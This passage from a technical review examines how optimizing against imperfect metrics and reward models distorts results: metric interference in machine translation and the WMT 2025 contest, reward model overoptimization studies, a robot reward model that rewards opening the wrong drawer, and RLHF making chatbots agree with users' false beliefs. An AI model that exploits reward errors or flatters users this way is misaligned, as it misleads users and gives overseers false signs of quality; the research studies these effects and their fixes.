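de Oliveira and colleagues fixed this in their own version of PESQ by estimating loudness in a way that ignores extreme values. On the test set, the repaired version's scores had a correlation of 0.973 with those of standard PESQ. Ordinary recordings therefore hardly distinguish a metric that falls for the click from one that doesn't, and a validation study on such recordings would probably rate the two about equally. The repair also doesn't stop the PESQetarian's artifacts, which exploit a different weakness.

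The scores also diverged without a network, when the researchers adjusted six recordings directly, value by value, to raise the PESQ version they used for training. On average, standard PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76 while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. For some recordings, standard PESQ eventually started to fall while the training version kept improving, because the optimizer had begun to exploit small differences between the two implementations.

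### What separates the successes from the failures

Neither the amount of optimization nor the choice of metric explains the results by itself. Selecting from 1,024 candidates improved Japanese translations, while selecting from 200 with COMET-QE made Russian ones worse. BLEURT was a usable training objective for translation into English but a disastrous one for translation into German.

More importantly, training can reach outputs that best-of-n can't, because best-of-n only selects from what the model already writes. Best-of-n failed on English-to-Icelandic translation because the models sometimes wrote Chinese already. The hotel review and the audio artifacts both appeared in training runs where the metric was the only constraint on the model.

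The better results often involved a second constraint. Fernandes and colleagues used a mix of metrics and model probability, and Yan and colleagues used either ordinary training or another metric. Shu and colleagues had no such constraint, but they stopped training when BLEURT stopped rising on held-out data, within one or two passes through the training set.

Selection raised human ratings most for the weakest models, whose outputs vary most in quality. The large English–German model was already strong, and even the best method raised its rating only from 4.28 to 4.33.

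None of these studies changed one factor at a time and had people judge every version. Fernandes and colleagues came closest by applying different selection rules to the same translation models. The other comparisons mix metrics, languages, baselines and optimization methods, so these explanations are plausible but not established.

### Optimizing one metric and reporting another

An optimized metric overstates quality, so researchers usually report a different one. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) examined how well this works. They call it "metric interference" when the metric used to evaluate a model, or a related metric, has also influenced the model's outputs.

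Researchers first tested a mild form of interference by training a small language model to translate, using 80,000 examples that one of three metrics had selected from a pool of 10 million. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. But nearly all the metrics, including those based on word overlap, gave higher scores to models trained on selected data than to those trained on random data. The improvement was therefore probably real, although the scores couldn't show which selection was best.

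Interference was much stronger when metrics chose the translations directly. The researchers generated 20 candidates per source text with Tower-v2, a translation model from the company Unbabel, and applied minimum Bayes risk decoding. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word or word piece. These are the English–Chinese results, where higher is better except for MetricX:

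| Translations chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |

According to an earlier study of how score differences relate to human preferences, a COMET gain of more than one point should mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. That study covered systems that hadn't used the metric, so Pombal and colleagues consider the figure too high for systems that have.

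The disagreement comes from the roughly 33% of translations for which COMET rose and chrF fell. For about 63%, the two metrics still moved in the same direction. Some disagreement is normal even without selection. When a 70-billion-parameter Tower model replaced the 7-billion one, with no selection, COMET and chrF agreed on more than 70% of translations. Under selection, the disagreements shifted in COMET's favor, and even translations whose chrF score hadn't changed tended to gain on COMET.

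The fall in chrF doesn't prove that quality fell, because chrF can penalize a good translation for using different words from the reference. In Tan and colleagues' study, human ratings rose sharply even though chrF++ still ranked smaller models below larger ones. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared COMET with human scores from the 2024 WMT contest, which included a version of Tower that used COMET to choose its translations. They found the same distortion, as COMET gave this system a larger advantage over its competitors than human raters did.

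Switching to a related metric doesn't solve the problem. Selecting by BLEURT distorted COMET's scores for individual translations in the same way, but less strongly. In the table, selecting by BLEURT also improved CometKiwi and MetricX, though it slightly lowered COMET. In the other three language directions tested, selecting by either COMET or BLEURT raised the other, so a researcher who optimized one and reported the other would have found an improvement. These metrics have similar designs and training data, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

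Language models used as judges have the same weakness. When a judge called Prometheus 2 chose Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust. It predicts what COMET would have said about a translation if nobody had optimized it:

1. Collect translations from a system that didn't use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
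2. Train a simple statistical model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. For the system that did use COMET, replace its COMET scores with the model's predictions.

The method needs no human ratings. The researchers tested it on 11 language pairs from the 2024 contest, where Tower had come first in every pair according to the automatic ranking but not according to people. They measured how well each metric compared Tower with the other systems, using the version of pairwise accuracy that accounts for statistical certainty:

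| | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust matched COMET over all comparisons and did slightly better against the strongest systems. More surprisingly, MetricX and XCOMET, the obvious alternatives, did a little worse than the metric that Tower had optimized. A version of MintAdjust that used only reference-based metrics and learned from many systems reached 0.866 over all comparisons. This gain was larger, but the version was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so the gain may partly reflect luck. MintAdjust also can't remove an error that all its input metrics share.

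### The 2025 translation contest

The organizers of WMT's 2025 contest published an automatic ranking before the human evaluation was finished, and warned that it might favor systems that had used metrics to choose among candidate translations (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). For most language pairs, they averaged the scores of two language models acting as judges and three trained metrics, MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. Some teams had optimized their systems for these same metrics, and some had used the judges' scoring method as a reward.

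The clearest case was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, which came first in the automatic ranking in every language pair but one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters placed it considerably below the top systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 language pairs.

The automatic scores already contained a hint of this. From English to Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first overall and Gemini eighth, but the judges and the trained metrics disagreed:

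| | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| MetricX (closer to zero is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 |

Both judges preferred Gemini. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first because of the three trained metrics, which belong to the group of similar metrics Pombal and colleagues had warned about. Averaging their scores with the other two doesn't cancel an error that all three share.

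Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every pair except English to Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. The organizers didn't trust learned metrics for Bhojpuri and used only chrF++, which ranked the system 21st of 35. The low rank could be a sign of interference in the other pairs, but the system may also just translate Bhojpuri badly.

The human result doesn't show that optimizing metrics made Shy-hunyuan-MT worse. It was still the strongest system among those with at most 20 billion parameters, open weights and public training data, and it was in the top group for ten language pairs. Without human ratings of the same model before optimization, nobody can tell how much of its quality came from optimizing metrics or how much of its lead on automatic metrics was false.

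The automatic ranking also influenced which systems people rated. There were too many entries for people to evaluate, so the organizers, Kocmi and colleagues, chose about 18 per language pair, mostly by automatic score. For the rest, they kept the automatic rank as the official result. A good system that wasn't optimized for the metrics could therefore lose its place in the human evaluation to a worse one that was.

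## Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers validate a reward model much as translation researchers validate a metric. People, or sometimes another language model, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs for the same input that it ranks correctly, which makes it more relevant to optimization than a system-level correlation. But accuracy ignores the size of score differences, counts every misranked pair equally no matter how harmful the mistake is, and depends on which responses the test contains.

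Developers usually train reward models on the same kind of comparison. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability that people prefer the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Training a reward model adjusts its scores $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. High accuracy on new pairs therefore shows that this training worked, but it doesn't show how the scores behave once another model is trained to raise them.

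### Two fields with the same problem

Gehrmann argues that research on reward models repeats mistakes already known from research on metrics, such as relying on spurious correlations, because researchers in the two fields rarely read each other's work. For each year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field and examined about 10,000 of their citations. Fewer than 10% were to papers in the other field, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers. These figures are rough because Gehrmann identified a cited paper's field by words such as "metric" or "reward" in its title or abstract.

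One example concerns a multilingual benchmark for reward models. Its creators found that large language models struggled with difficult pairs of translations, and concluded that the task needed more sophisticated methods. They hadn't tried a translation metric. Gehrmann tested the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which has only 550 million parameters, and got these accuracies:

| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
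|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

The old metric did best for translations into Chinese and nearly matched the best model for German, but it was clearly worse for English. A second test involved judging whether a news article supported a summary. A metric trained for this task correlated with human judgments at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best of the general-purpose language models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

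Gehrmann also doubts that a general benchmark can rank reward models fairly. A company's reward model has to reflect the company's policies, such as which requests its chatbot should refuse, so two good reward models may rightly score the same response differently.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a language model against each one.

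The gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. These curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, but in both curves $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimization becomes harmful. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

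Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size, so the advantage of a larger reward model came entirely from its smaller $\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times didn't help. A larger language model started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

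One prompt in the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, with a reward of 0.23. Its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top response was a description of a tornado, which had a higher reward of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top response was a description of a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

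The gold model evidently makes mistakes too. If the small reward models learned some of those mistakes from its labels, exploiting them would have counted as an improvement. With human raters, measured quality might have started to fall earlier.

The researchers suspected that reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. They found weak evidence for this. But all their reward models had the same architecture and were trained on labels from the same gold model, while the reward models that developers choose between can differ in both respects.

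### Similar accuracy, different results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the human preferences for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it, giving 90 combinations.

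The researchers optimized the original Llama model with best-of-n and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. They measured how much of the possible improvement each reward model achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the model optimized for the imperfect reward, and $\pi^*$ is the one optimized for the true reward.

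Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this fraction for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models therefore tended to give better results, but reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy should imply if a reward model's errors are random and normally distributed. Their equations simplify to a short formula. At an accuracy of $a$, the share of any increase in reward that reflects real improvement is

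$$\cos^2\bigl(\pi(1-a)\bigr)$$

where $\pi$ is the number, not a model. The share is 21% at an accuracy of 65%, half at 75% and about 90% at 90%. The experiments didn't always follow the expected relationship. With one reward model as the truth, the true reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection got stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the imperfect reward models, including some with similar accuracy to those in the first case.

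These reward models differed only in how many reversed preferences they had learned from. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared a more varied set in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to score the one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%.

The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO. Before this training it averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tests, so they aren't comparable with the PPO scores:

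| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones from the Tulu family | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the Tulu family, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained only on a different set of prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

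The benchmark can be used to spot a terrible reward model, but not to pick the best of several good ones. Among the nine good reward models, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better PPO result, and the best result, 60.7, came from the model with the second-lowest score, 55.5. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26 for these nine models, but 0.88 when the three deliberately bad ones are included. Similarly, two bad systems produced nearly all of YiSi-2's correlation in the 2019 translation contest.

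The similar results don't prove that the nine reward models were equally safe to optimize. For each one, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training runs, so any decline later in a run wouldn't appear in the scores. There may also have been little room for improvement, because a model trained directly on the same preference data, without a separate reward model, scored 60.3.

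The Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, but PPO with them improved the language model by at most 2.3 points. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model, so the mismatch arose from their later training. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model.

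Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much better. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a 0.87 correlation with the average result of best-of-16 selection. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak language model to write the responses because, with stronger models, more of the 16 responses were correct and the choice of reward model mattered less.

### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

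*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy doesn't measure how much rewards vary among a model's likely outputs. Reinforcement learning favors outputs with above-average rewards, so a model changes very little if all its likely outputs get nearly the same reward.

Suppose a reward model puts every likely output in the correct order but gives them all scores between 0.500 and 0.501, while very unlikely outputs get scores near −1. Its accuracy is 100%, but training with it hardly changes the model. A less accurate reward model whose scores for the likely outputs range from 0 to 1 could improve true quality much faster.

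How quickly a language model improves depends partly on the variance of the reward over the model's own outputs for a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time needed to improve quality by a given amount. This limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the average variance, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the limit ten times longer. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. Training on an imperfect reward model could even work better than training on the true reward, if the imperfect one separated the likely outputs more clearly.

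The variance also depends on which language model is learning, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. This might help explain why the Llama-based reward models improved Tulu so little, although Tulu may also have learned to exploit their errors. The PPO scores alone can't show whether the cause was slow learning or over-optimization.

### Which tests predict the result better?

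Some of the weak correlations come from poorly designed tests. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 test designs using 14 reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They chose mathematics because checking whether an answer is correct provides a true reward without human raters.

For each reward model, they selected from up to 1,024 solutions per problem and fitted the best-of-n curve from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They fitted one curve $f$ to the true reward and another, $g$, to the reward model's own score, and calculated

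$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Kim and colleagues call $\gamma$ the degree of over-optimization. In this report's terms it is broader than that, because it also counts the ordinary gap that random errors create while quality is still rising.

Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so a cheap test that predicts it would be useful. The table gives the squared correlation between $\gamma$ and the results of six of the designs, with one of the two language models in the study:

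| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Squared correlation with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One by a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by the same version of GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | 0.21 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
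| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The math section of the original RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, followed the first design. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could recognize many correct solutions by length or style. The best designs removed this clue and compared each correct solution with wrong ones from several models.

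The benchmark designs that best predicted $\gamma$ weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One design had a squared correlation of nearly 0.9 with $\gamma$ and 0.74 with PPO performance, while another exceeded 0.83 with PPO performance. Kim and colleagues treat this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmarks, but with only 14 reward models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues found smaller gains from changing the accuracy test. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the result of optimization from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n, and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Taking the responses from the language model that would later be optimized didn't reliably raise the correlation.

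The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy on comparisons between mediocre and bad responses best predicted the results of best-of-n, while accuracy on comparisons between good and mediocre ones best predicted those of PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's more aggressive optimization, which means the reward model is scoring good responses for more of the training.

### Benchmarks that claim to predict training results

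Other results for benchmarks are more encouraging. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), by many of the same researchers as Kim and colleagues' study, reports that scores on its benchmark correlate strongly with the results of optimization, while scores on the original RewardBench correlate only weakly. Like the best designs above, the new benchmark compares one correct solution with many wrong ones.

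*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark designed to predict how good a language model will be after training. It combines human preferences with problems whose answers a program can check. But when Malik and colleagues applied it to their 17 reward models, the three Llama-based ones scored highest on the checkable problems. This suggests that a benchmark that works well for one training setup can still mislead a team using a different one.

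Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Both responses in each pair are good in general, but only one meets that user's needs. The researchers then used six reward models to optimize a small language model, and a larger one judged how well its responses met users' needs. These are averages over three subject areas:

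| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best results with both methods, and the benchmark predicted how the models would rank better than two older personalized benchmarks did. But the Spearman correlation between benchmark scores and results was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, a coefficient of at least 0.37 would occur by chance about one time in four.

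Ma and colleagues argue that the ranking is reliable because they measured each accuracy on hundreds of pairs. That makes the individual accuracies precise, but it doesn't make up for having so few reward models. The PPO coefficient would be 0.90 without InternLM2-1.8B, which was barely better than chance on the benchmark but came second in both kinds of optimization.

The language model scored 0.136 before optimization. PPO with Skywork-V2-3B or InternLM2-20B lowered that score, although both reward models ordered about two thirds of the benchmark pairs correctly. The drop could not have been predicted from accuracy, because Skywork-V2-1B had almost the same accuracy as Skywork-V2-3B and PPO with it improved the model. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, so a more cautious training run might have avoided the drop.

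## Which of a metric's errors does optimization amplify?

Optimization amplifies the errors that give bad outputs above-average scores. Even if good outputs score higher, a bad output only has to outscore most of what the model already produces, which is easy if the model usually fails.

### How training changes the mix of outputs

Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible model reweights each output $y$ according to its metric score $m(y)$:

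$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{m(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{m/\beta}\right]}$$

Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time. Another 15% of its outputs are failures that look plausible, and the remaining 65% are plain failures. With $\beta = 0.25$, the formula gives these shares:

| | Share before | Score | Multiplier $e^{m/\beta}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
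| Successes | 20% | 0.80 | 24.5 | 52% |
| Plausible failures | 15% | 0.75 | 20.1 | 32% |
| Plain failures | 65% | 0.20 | 2.2 | 15% |

Successes and plausible failures both more than double, replacing plain failures. The metric scores every success above every failure, so it would pass a ranking test. A team that tracked only the success rate would see an improvement and miss the rise in plausible failures.

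Under light optimization, a group's share of the outputs grows if its average score is above the overall average, which is 0.40 here. Stronger optimization eventually favors successes over plausible failures, but slowly, because their scores differ by only 0.05. Plausible failures peak at 34% when $\beta$ is about 0.17 and don't return to 15% until $\beta$ falls to about 0.035. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the small gap matters less. Plausible failures peak at 24% with three candidates and drop below 15% with eight.

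### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) reports this pattern in robots. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A reward model called Robometer used eight camera frames and the instruction to estimate the probability that the robot had succeeded, while the simulator recorded which drawers actually moved. The researchers counted a "wrong-object failure" when the robot failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open.

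They started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations, and fine-tuned it with PPO. Some runs used Robometer's score as the reward. Control runs used the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and the training recipe that Robometer's developers had published. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of tests and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. These are the changes in percentage points:

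| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The ground-truth change of 1.6 points is within the margin of error. Since the task, starting policy and optimizer were the same, the learned rewards must have caused the extra wrong-object failures. The table understates the problem because some successful robots opened both drawers. Counting those, Robometer training raised by 15.7 points the share of tests in which the upper drawer opened further.

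The researchers repeated the experiment from another starting policy and compared each test before and after training. Of the tests that ended in some other kind of failure before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. As in the invented example, training mostly turned plain failures into the two higher-scoring outcomes.

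Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition:

| | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14-point difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but it excludes zero.

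### An accuracy figure that hid the problem

Robometer had looked accurate. A common test of a reward model is AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. On the starting policy's behavior, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But it was only 0.539 when the failures were wrong-object failures, barely better than a coin flip, and 0.914 when they were other failures. The overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by how common each kind of failure was:

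$$0.850 = \frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914$$

Wrong-object failures had just 17% of the weight in Robometer's overall AUROC. Even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, that AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all outcomes together 0.32. Optimization therefore favored wrong-object failures almost as strongly as successes.

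The researchers also changed the instruction and rescored the same recordings. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", recordings of the robot opening the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than recordings of it opening the top one (0.60), which had been failures under the original instruction. Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named.

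### Predicting the failure before training

Luo and colleagues turned the formula into a check that a team can do before training. The team runs the starting policy, labels each outcome and scores it with the reward model. If a bad outcome's average score is higher than that of the outcomes it competes with, training will probably make the bad outcome more common. The check took 120 to 512 test runs in their studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

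It isn't always obvious which outcomes compete. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position, whichever cube was there. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only if the decoy was in that position. They fixed a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

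| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted increase? | Wrong stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on the true outcome eliminated wrong stacks, so the policy could have learned the task. The third arrangement is the most demanding test, because applying the formula to each color separately would have given the wrong prediction for near-red. Robometer gave blue decoys low scores, and the policy chose much the same positions for both colors, so training with blue decoys also discouraged it from taking near-red decoys.

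In all nine studies of this kind, the check correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true one. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The formula predicted the size of changes less reliably. For one reward, a classifier trained to recognize success, it predicted that success would rise by 33 points, but the actual rise was 16. The formula only reweights what the starting policy already does, whereas training can create new behavior and may stop well short of the optimum.

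The check also works only for failures that someone has thought to label separately. In the drawer task, all failures together averaged about 0.25, below the overall average of 0.32, so a team that put every failure in one category would have received no warning.

### Removing the score for the wrong object

Training more gently didn't solve the problem. Wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so stopping earlier would have reduced both the failures and the gains from training.

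Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated run, they moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its original position, rendered the frames again and scored them. The average score for wrong-object failures in the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19. This was now below the overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted that optimization would not amplify these failures.

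Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the ground truth. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the repaired policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

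Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the repair worked by removing the visible evidence of progress with the wrong object. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimeter. Nearly all successful robots had nudged another drawer, and training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 tests.

The repair requires a simulator in which objects can be put back. There is no obvious equivalent for a translation or a chatbot's answer.

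### Why chatbots learn to agree with users

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to explain why chatbots often become more sycophantic after training on human preferences. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The optimum then changes the probability of agreement by

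$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\,e^{m/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{m/\beta}\right]}$$

Optimization makes agreement more common if agreeing responses have a higher average $e^{m/\beta}$ than corrections do. Under light optimization, this means agreeing responses have a higher average score. The change is small for a model that almost never agrees with the false belief, because there is little agreement to amplify.

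Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions.

The researchers then applied best-of-n with a model that hadn't been told to agree or disagree. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward model favored agreement and decreased on the others, as predicted. This is good evidence for the mechanism under best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, the researchers compared only one trained model with its starting version and found that the trained one was more sycophantic.

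They also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

$$\lambda = \beta \log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{m/\beta}\mid g=1\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{m/\beta}\mid g=0\right]}$$

whenever this is positive. Applied to the plausible failures in the invented example, the penalty is about 0.25. It would keep them at 15% of outputs and let successes rise to 66% instead of 52%. But somebody has to detect the bad responses first, and a detector used in training is another metric that the model can learn to exploit. The researchers didn't test their penalty.

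Their analysis also shows a weakness in any check based on average scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while corrections score 0 except for one in ten that scores 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so light optimization makes agreement more common. But once $\beta$ falls below about 1.07, optimization favors the rare high-scoring corrections enough to make agreement less common than it was at the start. If a bad behavior had the rare high scores instead, it would pass the check and then become dominant under stronger optimization.

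### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The formula describes where training ends if it reaches the optimum. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how it gets there. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, each output has a logit, a number that determines its probability relative to the others. The logit changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(m(y)-\bar m\bigr)$$

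where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability and $\bar m$ is the model's current average score.

Two kinds of error are therefore mostly harmless. If a bad output scores below the average, its logit falls whether the score is slightly too high or much too low, so the error matters little. Wrongly scoring an excellent output below the average does matter. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero.

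The second result is compatible with the rare exploit, which ruined quality although it made up only one output in 1,000. Shang and colleagues' proof assumes that scores lie between −1 and 1 and that training lasts for a limited time. As training gets longer, misjudged outputs must be exponentially rarer for the result to hold. A rare exploit can therefore be harmless early in training and still dominate later.

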